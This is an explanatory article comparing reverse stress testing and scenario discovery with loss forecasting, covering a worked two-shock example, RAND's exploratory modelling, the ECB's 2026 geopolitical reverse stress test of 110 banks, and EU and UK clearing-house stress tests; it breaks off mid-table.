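# Reverse stress testing and scenario discovery as alternatives to loss forecasting

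## Forecasting losses and searching for failures

A loss forecast is an estimate of how much a system will lose, given as an expected amount or as the probability that the loss exceeds a stated amount. Banks and insurers use these forecasts to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and public agencies use them to choose between plans. In reverse stress testing and scenario discovery, the analyst first decides what counts as failure, such as the insolvency of a bank or a water shortage in a growing city, and then looks for the conditions that would cause it. Reverse stress testing spread through bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed scenario discovery to plan for futures that nobody could predict. Researchers now run similar searches on models of AI agents, which are AI systems that take a sequence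 of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. In these models, an error by one agent can spread to the rest.

### The methods in one notation

A model takes the shocks x that hit a system, such as a rise in interest rates together with a fall in house prices, and computes a loss L(x). The system fails if L(x) ≥ ℓ, where the failure threshold ℓ is the level of loss or damage that counts as failure. Somebody has to choose ℓ before the search starts.

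A forward stress test fixes one bad scenario x and computes the loss L(x). Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, give as standard examples a portfolio's loss when interest rates rise by three percentage points and its loss when share prices fall by 30%. A reverse stress test fixes the failure and works back to the scenarios that would cause it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lists insolvency, illiquidity and a breach of regulatory ratios as possible starting points in its current guideline, *Stress testing* (2026). Authors do not always keep to this usage. Sparviero and Viola describe reverse testing in the same way, but their own method starts with a prescribed shock to one class of assets and fills in the most likely movements of the others, which completes a scenario for a forward test.

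The failure set contains every combination of shocks and assumptions for which L(x) ≥ ℓ. It usually has infinitely many members, most of them absurd, so a reverse stress test also needs a plausibility measure, which ranks scenarios by how far they lie from normal conditions or how likely they are. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) selects the most probable scenario that breaches a bank's capital limit and calls it the design point, a term from structural engineering.

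Scenario discovery instead looks for a simple description of the same set, such as "low rainfall and high demand". The analyst runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different values of x, marks the runs that fail, and uses a statistical search to find a description of where they lie. The analyst then judges the description by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside the described region, and its density, the share of runs inside the region that are failures. If 120 runs fail, and a region holds 100 runs of which 90 fail, its coverage is 75% and its density is 90%.

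Finding the failure set requires only the model and the threshold, but forecasting also requires a probability distribution over x. The probability of failure is the total probability of the failure set, so the distribution must be accurate far from normal conditions, where data are thinnest. The expected loss is the average of L(x) over the same distribution.

### A worked example with two shocks

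Suppose the loss is L = 4a + 3b, where a and b are two shocks measured in standard deviations from their normal level, and failure means a loss of at least 15. The failure set is every point (a, b) on or above the line 4a + 3b = 15. We can find this set without knowing how likely any combination of a and b is.

Now let a and b be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density falls with distance from the origin, so the most plausible failure is the point on the line closest to (0, 0). That point is 15/5 = 3 from the origin in the direction (4, 3), a vector of length 5, so a = 2.4 and b = 1.8. The loss is normally distributed with standard deviation √(16 + 9) = 5, so a loss of 15 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of failure is 0.13%.

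If the two shocks instead have a correlation of 0.5, bad values of a tend to arrive with bad values of b. The variance of the loss rises to 16 + 9 + 2 × 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 37 and its standard deviation to 6.08. The threshold is then only 2.47 standard deviations away, and the probability of failure rises about fivefold, to 0.68%. The failure set does not change, and the most plausible failure moves only slightly, to about (2.23, 2.03).

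When shocks are correlated, the distance measure has to account for it, because a joint move that follows the correlation is more likely than an equally large one that goes against it. The Mahalanobis distance is commonly used for this. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) explains it as the number of standard deviations of a joint move, adjusted for correlation. For two standardised shocks a and b with correlation ρ, the squared distance is (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, the new design point lies at distance 2.47 and the old one, (2.4, 1.8), at 2.50. A risk manager who had assumed independence and prepared for the old scenario would have prepared for nearly the right one, but would have understated the chance of failure by a factor of five.

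One further assumption is that the shocks are negatively correlated. Another keeps them uncorrelated, with the same standard deviations, but gives them fatter tails (a joint Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom), so extreme values are more common.

| Assumption about the shocks | Most plausible failure (a, b) | Distance | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | (2.40, 1.80) | 3.00 | 0.13% |
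| Normal, correlation 0.5 | (2.23, 2.03) | 2.47 | 0.68% |
| Normal, correlation −0.5 | (2.88, 1.15) | 4.16 | 0.0016% |
| Fat-tailed, uncorrelated | (2.40, 1.80) | 3.00 | 0.66% |

Fat tails multiply the probability of failure by five but do not move the design point. Changing the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 multiplies the probability by more than four hundred and noticeably shifts the design point, from a failure driven mostly by shock a to one that needs both shocks about equally. The ranking of failures is therefore less sensitive to these assumptions than their probability is, though it still depends on some knowledge of how shocks move together.

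The distance is easy to overinterpret. Hurlin and colleagues convert it into a score, the probability of any joint shock at least as extreme as the design point. In the independent case the score is 1.1%, more than eight times the probability of failure, because it includes extreme shocks in every direction, even harmless ones. The design point is also not a worst case, since shocks of (10, 10) would cause a loss of 70. If the failure set has an irregular shape, a very different scenario may be almost as plausible as the design point, so Hurlin and colleagues also collect every failure scenario that is nearly as likely as the most likely one.

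Breuer and colleagues use the same geometry in the forward direction. They fix a maximum distance and search within it for the scenario with the largest expected loss. In the independent example, the largest loss within distance 3 is 15, again at (2.4, 1.8). They search because hand-picked scenarios can miss ones that are both harmful and plausible, which creates "an illusion of safety".

### Deep uncertainty and the work at RAND

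The example took the formula for L as given. Suppose the two shocks also make each other worse, so the true loss is 4a + 3b + ab. Shocks of (2, 1.5) produce a loss of 12.5 under the first formula, which is safe, and 15.5 under the second, which is a failure. An analyst using the first formula would draw the failure set in the wrong place, and estimating probabilities more carefully would not correct the error.

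In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave the name deep uncertainty to situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. In our notation, a dispute over the model is about L, one over probabilities is about the distribution of x, and one over values is often about ℓ. Some later RAND definitions mention only the model and the probabilities. Searching for failures removes the need to settle the probabilities, but does not by itself address errors in the model. To deal with those, analysts usually treat the doubtful parts of the model as further components of x and vary them along with the shocks.

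That response goes back to Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher. His *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992) describes a fictional combat simulation that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff commission to decide which weapons to buy. The builders include every factor that might matter, and the program grows to several million lines. It becomes so slow to set up that its operators can run only a few cases, and critics find outputs that make no sense. The project collapses, and work begins on a replacement. Bankes blamed the lack of experimental checks rather than the program's size, since nobody can stage a third world war repeatedly to test a combat model. Very large models of airflow and of nuclear explosions had worked well, even with primitive software, because experiments could check their predictions.

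Bankes argued that where no such check is possible, a run of the model is a computational experiment. It shows what follows from a set of assumptions, including consequences that may surprise the people who made the assumptions, but it does not predict what will happen. He therefore recommended building several simple models instead of one enormous one, and looking for conclusions that hold in all the plausible versions. He called the computer in this role a "prosthesis for the imagination". *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published in the journal Operations Research, brought the argument to a wider readership.

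Lempert and colleagues turned this into a procedure for choosing plans, called robust decision making. Analysts test plans against many possible futures and prefer a plan that does acceptably in most of them to one that is ideal for a single predicted future. Someone proposes a plan and claims it will perform well whatever happens, and a computer searches for plausible futures in which it fails. If the search finds none, the case for the plan is stronger, but how much stronger depends on the search. Bankes had already conceded that nobody can run every plausible model, so people must use judgement to choose which cases to try.

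RAND used this procedure to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, re-examine a 2005 plan that had ignored climate change (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). The plan counted as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. It failed in 120 of 200 simulated futures. Scenario discovery then picked out three of six uncertain factors. High costs arose only when precipitation fell by 10% or more, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by 3% or more, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future.

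The figure of 120 in 200 is a count of model runs, not a 60% chance of failure, because nobody had agreed on how likely each future was. The agency could still use such counts to compare plans. With a review every five years and corrections if supply fell behind, the original measures failed in about 30 of the same futures. The version that the agency chose also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, and it failed in 25.

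This approach can still use probabilities. Lempert and colleagues (2003) thought they were most useful late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties matter, and advised asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

### From stories to probabilities

The results of all these methods range from qualitative to quantitative. The most qualitative result is a story about how failure could happen, without numbers. A bank that held many complex credit products before 2008 could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, and whether its hedges would still work in a market with no buyers. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) gives this as an example of what a reverse stress test could have uncovered.

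At the quantitative end stands a probability or an expected amount of loss, such as the 0.13% in the worked example.

Semi-quantitative results lie between them. They give a ranking, or a tipping value at which the outcome changes, but no probability of loss. A RAND analysis of terrorism insurance produced a result of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed an act that guaranteed them federal compensation for losses from very large attacks. When the act came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it would cost or save taxpayers money. The RAND analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that two of them mattered most. One was the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion, about twice the 2001 losses. The other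 was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay for.

The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that this share would be zero, and had estimated that the act would cost taxpayers money. According to Lempert and colleagues (the 2013 summary), almost any other assumption would have reversed their answer. A legislator can use that finding without forecasting what Congress will do, and only has to judge whether Congress would really pay the uninsured nothing after a catastrophic attack. The account of the study's influence is RAND's own, but readers can check the logic without it. A forecast that depends on one doubtful assumption is less useful to a decision-maker than the value at which that assumption changes the answer.

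### Bank supervision, cascades and missing data

Bank supervisors turned to reverse stress tests because forward ones had failed. In 2009 the Basel Committee reviewed how banks had tested themselves before the financial crisis and found that their "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings. When risk managers proposed harsher scenarios, senior managers often considered them implausible. Most senior managers also saw little value in studying events that could destroy the bank, because such events were very unlikely. In its new principles, the committee asked banks to identify scenarios that could threaten their survival, and recommended this especially for new products and markets that had never been under severe strain.

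The review also found that most of the models assumed past statistical relationships would continue, but correlations estimated in calm years proved unreliable once the crisis began. This problem damages loss forecasts most, though it also affects reverse stress tests that use historical correlations to measure plausibility.

The crisis began when defaults on American mortgages lowered the prices of securities built from those mortgages and exposed flaws in the models banks used to value the securities. Buyers withdrew because they could not tell what the securities were worth. Banks were left holding loans they had meant to sell, began to doubt one another's solvency, and hoarded cash. Short of funds, market participants sold whatever they still could, which spread the trouble to markets unrelated to mortgages.

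A cascade model represents how a failure or error in one part of a network can cause failures in others. The parts may be banks that owe each other money, or AI agents that pass work to each other. The loss in such a model is seldom a simple sum like 4a + 3b. A shock slightly too small to make the first part fail may cause almost no loss, while a slightly larger one may make many parts fail.

The loss from such events is hard to forecast because they seldom happen, which leaves little data on its size. The Basel Committee noted that system-wide feedback effects are generally absent from the historical data that banks use for daily risk management. Even for a simple system, a short record is weak evidence of how often failure occurs. If the two shocks in the worked example strike once a year, independently from one year to the next, failure occurs on average once in about 740 years when they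 are uncorrelated and once in about 146 years when their correlation is 0.5. The probability of twenty years without a failure is 97% in the first case and 87% in the second, so such a record barely helps to distinguish a system from one that fails five times as often.

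## The European Central Bank's 2026 reverse stress test of 110 banks

The Basel Committee's 2009 advice was not binding. That December, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks and insurers, made reverse stress tests compulsory and gave firms a year to prepare. Paul Sharma, the FSA's director of prudential policy, said it was essential for firms to identify what could cause their business to fail, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade paper.

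### What the British rule requires

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that took over bank supervision in 2013, still publishes the original text, *Reverse stress testing*. It required a firm to identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they were. If the risk of failure was higher than the firm was willing to tolerate, the firm had to take measures to prevent or reduce it, which might include changing the plan. The firm also had to document the test's design and results, and its senior managers or governing body had to approve them at least once a year. A company in a group had to run the test both for itself and for the whole group.

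Under the FSA's definition, a business plan fails when the market loses so much confidence in a firm that the firm can no longer carry on its business, for instance because trading partners refuse to deal with it or shareholders refuse to put in new money. This can happen well before the firm's own money runs out. The definition did not specify an amount of lost capital, so to set its failure threshold ℓ, each firm had to judge how others would react, although the FSA could ask it to put a figure on that judgment.

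The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), which collects its answers from question sessions held for firms in 2010, explains how it expected firms to search for scenarios in which they would fail. A firm should start with many scenarios and eliminate those that were implausible or that it would survive. A scenario counted only if the firm failed after using every rescue action already available to it. The firm should then ask which of those actions it could strengthen now, or what new ones it could prepare. It had to look three to five years ahead, but also consider sudden failures, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud.

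Firms also asked whether they had to express likelihood as a number, and the FSA told them that ranking the scenarios was enough. A firm could thus meet its legal duty to assess likelihood with a semi-quantitative result, without producing a loss forecast.

The rule has hardly changed since. The PRA (2015) moved it into its own rulebook almost word for word, and the 2022 version, the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing*, differs mainly in which groups of companies it covers. The guidance has loosened in one respect. The FSA wrote that a firm "should" consider scenarios in which the failure of a major trading partner, or of a large participant in its markets, causes it to fail. The latest revision of *SS31/15* (2015), the PRA's statement of what supervisors expect, uses "could" instead.

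The FSA noted in 2011 that the Basel Committee and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU supervisors, were also introducing the requirement elsewhere, to differing extents. In its 2018 guidelines, the EBA likewise named an unviable business model as a possible starting point.

Under all these rules, each bank runs its own test, mostly for its own use. The risk consultant Gerd-Jan van Wiggen (2026) wrote in *How do you break a bank?* that banks regularly run reverse stress tests, but regulators seldom include them in the tests they order. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ordered a reverse stress test for 2026.

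### A fixed loss and a free choice of scenario

In December 2025 the ECB (2025) announced that 110 banks would have to identify geopolitical events that could reduce their core capital ratio by at least 300 basis points. A few of the banks it supervises did not take part, for example because their parent company was already doing so or because they were merging.

This ratio, the Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, is a bank's CET1 capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. CET1 is the capital that absorbs losses first, mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept. In risk-weighted assets, a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with €15 billion of CET1 and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 15%. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall of 300 basis points would lower this bank's ratio to 12%. That could happen if the bank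 lost €3 billion, or if it lost €2 billion while its borrowers became riskier and its risk-weighted assets rose to about €108 billion.

The ECB's final report, *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), bases the 300-basis-point target on years in the past 15 to 20 when a banking sector in the EU lost capital. This period includes the global financial crisis and the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. The median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points, and the ECB set its target somewhat higher. The target therefore represents a bad year by historical standards, but probably not one of the worst. It was a minimum, and about a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss.

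A fall of 300 basis points is also not a failure in the British sense. A bank that drops from 15% to 12% has taken a serious loss, but it is still solvent and may well keep its customers' confidence. The ECB set ℓ at the same level for all banks, one it could defend with data, but the test therefore did not identify what would make each bank fail.

The 2026 exercise set the same minimum loss for all banks, which let supervisors compare the scenarios that would cause it. In the EBA's regular test, held every two years, all banks face the same scenario and supervisors compare the losses.

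The ECB asked banks to trace the damage through three channels. In the financial market channel, uncertainty makes investors avoid risk, which moves prices and raises funding costs. In the real economy channel, disrupted trade and more expensive commodities hurt the companies and households that owe the bank money. The safety and security channel covers physical damage, armed conflict, cyberattacks and hybrid threats.

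Banks could not assume any help from governments beyond what governments had already approved, because the ECB thought a prudent bank should not count on extraordinary support. Without this rule, a bank that assumed a generous rescue of its borrowers would have needed a far more extreme war to reach the target. Banks could, however, assume that central banks would change interest rates.

The last instruction shaped the results more than any other. The ECB wanted the scenario that was most relevant and material for each bank, and stated that this need not be the most likely scenario. It therefore prescribed no common measure of plausibility (a later section describes formal ones). The FSA, by contrast, had wanted the most likely of the scenarios that would destroy a firm.

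### What the banks reported

The banks most often began their scenarios with military conflicts, disruptions to supply chains and energy, economic sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability or cyberattacks. Each bank could combine up to five triggers. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. Other frequent choices were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown of trade between China and the United States, and tension in the Taiwan Strait.

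Most of the damage came through the real economy. The scenarios were either ordinary recessions or stagflation, in which output falls while prices rise. Interest rates rose in some and fell in others. Capital often fell because of loan losses. Lower interest income was another frequent cause, especially where rates fell. Military conflict particularly hurt loans in agriculture, accommodation and food services, while cyberattacks and a loss of confidence hurt manufacturing and transport. Fee and trading income also fell at banks with large trading businesses.

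The banks differed widely in how large the shocks had to be to reach the target. The ECB compared each bank's assumed shocks, such as the fall in output or house prices, with the historical distribution of the same variable. According to the ECB, a bank that needed the most extreme shocks may have a low risk profile, or its model may respond too weakly to them.

In the worked example with two shocks, the loss was 4a + 3b, and the nearest point at which it reached 15 lay at a distance of 3. For a bank half as sensitive, with a loss of 2a + 1.5b, the nearest point with the same loss is (4.8, 3.6), at a distance of 6. If the bank really is half as sensitive, it can withstand larger shocks. If its true loss is 4a + 3b and only its model has the smaller coefficients, it will reach the threshold at half the distance it expects. Its submission is identical in both cases, so a supervisor needs evidence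 from outside the test to tell them apart, such as the bank's losses in earlier recessions or the results of banks with similar loans.

The ECB had reason to doubt the models of at least some banks. In a few submissions, loan losses fell during the crisis, and in others interest income reacted unusually strongly or hardly at all. Some banks were too optimistic about business growth during the downturn. Other banks' simulations had no clear connection to the loans most vulnerable to the events they described, so the losses did not, in effect, follow from the scenario.

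The banks' liquidity projections were also a weak spot. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with the net amount it would have to pay out over 30 days of stress, and regulators require at least 100%. Over the year of the scenario, in which every bank loses a large part of its capital, the median ratio fell only from 186% to 163%. The ECB did not take this as proof of strength. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity, although past crises suggest that lenders and depositors tend to withdraw from a bank whose capital is shrinking. Some also assumed little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity, while at others the foreign-currency ratio fell below 100%. The median therefore partly reflects models that omit the link between losses and withdrawals.

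Banks also had to list the operational disruptions their scenario could bring. Of the 110, 86 named cyberattacks and 57 put them first. Disruption of services from outside providers came next, with 44. These counts understate the concern about cyberattacks, because several of the 24 banks that did not list them had assumed attacks on power grids or other critical infrastructure elsewhere in their scenario and counted the resulting loan losses there.

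These disruptions did not count towards the 300 basis points, however. A bank whose payment systems stop working for two weeks could lose its customers while its capital ratio barely moves. Under the British definition that would be a failure, and a bank would have to search for what could cause it. The ECB's exercise searched for capital losses and treated the most frequently named operational threat as a supplement. The ECB only urged banks to include cyber risk in their regular stress tests.

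### Rescue plans that depend on other banks

The ECB also asked each bank what it would do if its scenario came true. Where banks estimated the effect of their planned actions, the actions would make up for a material share of the lost capital. The ECB sorted the actions by how much they depend on conditions outside the bank. The table lists some of them.

| Planned action | Share of banks | Dependence on outside conditions |
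|---|---|---|
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% | Depends on them |
| Change interest rates on deposits or loans | 39% | Depends on them |
| Raise new share capital | 22% | Depends on them |
| Cut or suspend dividends and other distributions | 59% | In the bank's hands, but conditions matter |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | In the bank's hands, but conditions matter |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% | In the bank's hands, but conditions matter |
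| Strengthen IT and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% | Largely independent |
| Cut costs | 44% | Largely independent |

Most of these plans looked reasonable to the ECB when considered one bank at a time. But a geopolitical crisis would hit many banks in the same months, and they would all use the same tools.

Selling loans is an example of a sound plan that can turn harmful. After its capital ratio falls to 12%, the bank from the earlier example has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It plans to sell €5 billion of loans that count in full towards its risk-weighted assets. Suppose the price of such loans falls by 0.1% for every €1 billion that banks put up for sale. If this bank sells alone, the price drops by 0.5% and the bank loses €25 million, but its ratio rises to 12.6% because its risk-weighted assets fall to €95 billion.

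If 44 banks, or 40% of the 110, each sell the same amount, buyers must absorb €220 billion and the price drops by 22%. Our bank loses €1.1 billion and its ratio falls to 11.5%, lower than if it had sold nothing. At a ratio of 12%, each euro of loans ties up 12 cents of capital, so a sale stops helping once the discount reaches 12%, which happens with 24 sellers.

The sizes and the price effect in this example are invented, and the effect would be weaker in practice because real portfolios differ. The ECB reported how many banks hoped to sell assets, but not how many euros of assets they hoped to sell. Some banks assumed they could sell loans at what the ECB called "ambitious prices" during a crisis, as one would expect of a bank that imagines it will be the only seller. The forced sales of 2008 had already shown that many banks may have to sell at once.

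A bank that withholds a dividend keeps the money whatever its competitors do. But if 59% of banks cut their distributions at once, investors may avoid bank shares, including the new ones that 22% of banks were planning to issue. The ECB criticised banks that had relied on such cuts without a solid understanding of how investors would react.

Cutting back on lending may be the most serious case because it affects borrowers. Half the banks would reduce or stop new business, and nearly half would tighten their standards. A company that cannot renew a loan at one bank normally goes to another, but that bank may have stopped lending too. Some of these companies would then default, adding to the loan losses that started the trouble. Yet most scenarios did not assume that banks would shrink their balance sheets on a large scale. The banks had therefore estimated their losses for an economy that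 still had access to credit, even though they proposed to restrict it.

Each bank computed a loss L(x) from the shocks x. Its true loss also depends on how the other banks respond to x, which it cannot compute because it does not know their plans. Each of the 110 banks could therefore identify its own failure set correctly and still overlook a scenario that every bank would survive if it responded alone, but that they would not all survive if they responded together. The same problem arises whenever many actors respond to a signal in the same way, and central banks have also looked for such herding among AI agents.

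The ECB saw the pattern only because it had all the banks' plans. It could count how many banks named each action, but it did not add the plans to the scenarios to test which would still work. That would have required a model of the whole banking system. In the clearing-house tests covered in the next section, supervisors run the search themselves and include several institutions at once.

British supervisors anticipated part of this. The FSA had said it might look for a common event that could bring down several firms, such as the failure of a company that provides an outsourced service to many of them, but it did not mention common rescue plans. The PRA now expects a bank to estimate the effects of a stress scenario first without any rescue actions and then with realistic ones, given market conditions in that scenario. Comparing the two estimates shows how much the bank relies on its plans,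 but not how many other banks rely on the same ones.

### Consequences for the banks

European supervisors set two kinds of additional capital for each bank. The Pillar 2 requirement is binding. Pillar 2 guidance is a further amount that supervisors expect the bank to hold for bad times, and they base it on the regular stress tests.

The 2026 exercise cannot change the guidance, because a loss that the supervisor prescribes in advance doesn't show which bank is riskier. It can affect the requirement, but only indirectly. The ECB may treat weaknesses in how a bank ran the test as weaknesses in its governance, which it grades in its annual review of each bank, and a poor grade can raise the requirement. The ECB (2026) said in its press release that supervisors would follow up with banks whose rescue plans looked too optimistic or whose liquidity had hardly reacted.

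The FSA's policy had been nearly the same. It promised not to turn the results directly into capital requirements, but warned that it might impose some if the results exposed shortcomings in how a firm was run. The PRA can also require a firm to take steps against a risk of failure that the test has revealed.

A bank that expects to be penalized for every weakness it reports will report few of them, so a supervisor who wants candid answers has reason not to tie the results to capital. But light consequences also give a bank less to fear if it treats the test as paperwork. The ECB relied on its supervisors to tell candid answers from perfunctory ones, and its complaint that some banks had taken a "rather rudimentary approach" suggests that they caught at least some of the latter.

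### Convenient scenarios

Critics can object that a bank free to choose its own scenario will choose a convenient one. It might pick a risk already in the news, for which it has a model and a plan, or a catastrophe so extreme that nobody could expect the bank to prepare for it.

Events soon tested the first suspicion. In late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB announced the test, war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened a global energy shock. According to *Crisis? Which crisis?* in the trade journal Central Banking, ECB officials felt vindicated in their choice of topic, but some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. A quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, but the ECB did not report how many had chosen it before the war began, so this share does not reliably measure foresight.

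The consulting firm KPMG (2026) judged the banks more favorably. It wrote that most had fixed their scenarios well before the fighting, and that in many of them the damage came from a sharp rise in energy prices, which drives companies into insolvency and people out of work, so that both default on their loans. A bank that had studied this chain was better prepared for the closure of the strait than one that had studied only tariffs, even if its scenario began in Ukraine. KPMG advises banks on such exercises and has an interest in presenting them as useful, but the point is sound. A search for failures can succeed by identifying how losses would arise, even if it gets the triggering event wrong.

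The war interrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms depend on. KPMG also pointed out that few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer, and that smaller banks often had no staff who could do this kind of analysis. No choice of scenario would have solved these problems.

It is harder to rule out that a bank chose an unnecessarily extreme scenario. In the worked example, shocks of (0, 5) produce a loss of exactly 15. A bank that reported them would have met its target, and at a distance of 5 it would look very safe. The milder shocks (2.4, 1.8) produce the same loss at a distance of 3, but the ECB's instructions did not require the bank to look for them. The target set a minimum loss without limiting the size of the shocks. Supervisors could question a scenario that seemed far-fetched, but they would have to find a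 milder one themselves to prove that it existed.

The British rule offers some protection here, because a firm must identify a range of circumstances and, under the FSA's guidance, keep the most likely. After the test, the ECB similarly advised banks to consider several scenarios. It could also require each bank to run scenarios it has already collected from a few of the bank's competitors. The bank would then find it much harder to avoid an inconvenient scenario, and comparing the results would help show whether its own model is insensitive.

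*The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, an academic's article in Central Banking, raises a different complaint, that only a market could determine the cost of insuring against losses from a geopolitical event and no such market exists. The criticism is correct in that the 110 scenarios do not produce an estimate of how much capital a bank should set aside for a war. But a market price would depend on investors' estimates of the war's likelihood and cost, so it would contain a loss forecast, and the ECB designed its test to work without one. A bank that knew the price would still have to find out which of its borrowers depend on Gulf energy and whether anyone would still buy its loans.

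## Reverse stress tests of clearing houses

Supervisors of clearing houses can test many firms together more easily than the ECB could, because a clearing house stands at the centre of its market and records what every member owes.

A clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), places itself between the buyer and the seller of a trade. If one bank agrees to buy oil from another in three months' time, the clearing house becomes the seller to the first bank and the buyer from the second, so neither bank depends on the other to pay. The firms that deal with the clearing house directly, called clearing members, include large banks, brokers and some industrial companies. Everyone else trades through a member.

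Every purchase on a clearing house's books matches a sale, so when prices change, the clearing house collects money from the members who lost and passes it to those who gained. It loses money only if a member stops paying and prices then move against that member's positions before the clearing house can close them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which regulates EU markets, concluded in its fourth test of clearing houses that neither defaults nor price shocks alone should endanger one. ESMA's report describes how energy prices moved violently after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but only one small member defaulted and the clearing houses survived.

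### Who pays when a member defaults

A clearing house's rules set the order in which it draws on different funds to cover losses from a member's default. Suppose a member defaults and closing its positions costs €500 million. The clearing house first uses the member's initial margin, the collateral it posted against its own positions, which is €300 million in this example. It then uses the €40 million the member paid into the default fund, a pool to which all members contribute in advance. Next, it adds €20 million of its own capital, known as its "skin in the game". The remaining €140 million comes from the other members' contributions to the default fund.

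If those contributions total €200 million, the prefunded resources amount to €560 million, and a loss 12% larger would exhaust them. The clearing house could then call for more money from the surviving members. If that money also ran out, it could pay less than it owes on winning positions, or cancel contracts.

The clearing house's own capital is a thin layer in the loss order. In March 2021, the clearing houses in ESMA's fourth test required €392 billion of margin and held €30.5 billion in default funds, but had committed only €0.6 billion of their own capital. The Bank of England plans to add a second layer of such capital in Britain. Its near-final rules make that layer smaller than first proposed and give clearing houses until April 2028 to comply (Wraight, 2026, *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans*).

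Regulators require clearing houses to hold enough prefunded resources to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest losses in "extreme but plausible" markets. The failure threshold ℓ therefore follows from the rules and the balance sheet, whereas the ECB had to choose its threshold.

### A grid of shocks and defaults

The supervisor's search raises the price shocks and the number of defaults step by step until the prefunded resources run out. ESMA's *EU-wide CCP stress test 2017 report* published the resulting losses in full. Each clearing house repriced its members' positions under a common scenario, and again with all the shocks multiplied by 1.2, 1.5 and 2. It had to reprice them each time because some losses, such as those on options, do not grow in proportion to the price move. ESMA then looked for the one to five corporate groups whose default would use up the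 most prefunded resources across the EU, and assumed they defaulted at every clearing house at once.

The table gives the losses left over after prefunded resources, in billions of euros, for the harshest of the three price scenarios.

| Size of shocks | 1 default | 2 defaults | 3 defaults | 4 defaults | 5 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | none | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| × 1.2 | none | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
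| × 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| × 2 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 14.3 |

The 0.0 for two defaults and unscaled shocks represents a shortfall of less than €1 million at one clearing house, BME Clearing. In the next row, ICE Clear Europe, which handles oil and gas contracts among others, has a shortfall of €0.7 billion. At 1.5 times the shocks, the total shortfall reaches €2.0 billion. Most of it is still at ICE Clear Europe, but a second default fund has also run out.

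In the first row, where the shocks are unscaled, a third default produces a shortfall of €0.4 billion, all of it at ICE Clear Europe. A single default causes a shortfall only when the shocks are 1.5 times as large. Losses also grow faster as the shocks get larger. With five defaults, the first 20% increase in the shocks adds €1.4 billion, while going from 1.5 to 2 times the original shocks adds €8.7 billion, about two and a half times as much per percentage point.

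ICE Clear Europe had covered its losses in the main test with two defaults, but the grid showed that either a third default or shocks 20% larger would have emptied its default fund. ESMA called this a high sensitivity to small changes. It added that further calls on the surviving members would have covered the shortfalls near the edge of the grid. This assumes that those members could pay.

### The latest results

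The newest published EU results, from ESMA (2024), cover 14 clearing houses in the EU and two in Britain, with positions from March 2023. ESMA also varied a third quantity, concentration costs, the extra losses from selling a position that is large relative to its market. At unscaled shocks, no prefunded resources ran out, even with five defaults and doubled concentration costs. With two defaults and concentration costs included, the first shortfall appeared at 1.5 times the shocks; with more defaults, it appeared at 1.2 times. Larger price shocks did more damage than extra defaults or higher concentration costs.

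ESMA concluded that the system was resilient, but warned that calmer markets could reverse the finding. Clearing houses base margin partly on recent volatility, and after several turbulent years, required margin had risen 56% since March 2021, to €612 billion. A test run shortly after a crisis therefore measures clearing houses when they are strongest, because their collateral can shrink during a long calm.

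The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* examined three clearing houses, which run six services with separate default funds. Its basic scenario included two-day falls of 16% in the FTSE 100 share index and 17% in the oil price. The Bank used historical data to estimate the scenario's probability at about 1 in 3,500, which covers only the price shocks and not the failure of a clearing house. All six services survived two defaults in this scenario. The table summarises the harsher combinations.

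| Service | What it clears | Result |
|---|---|---|
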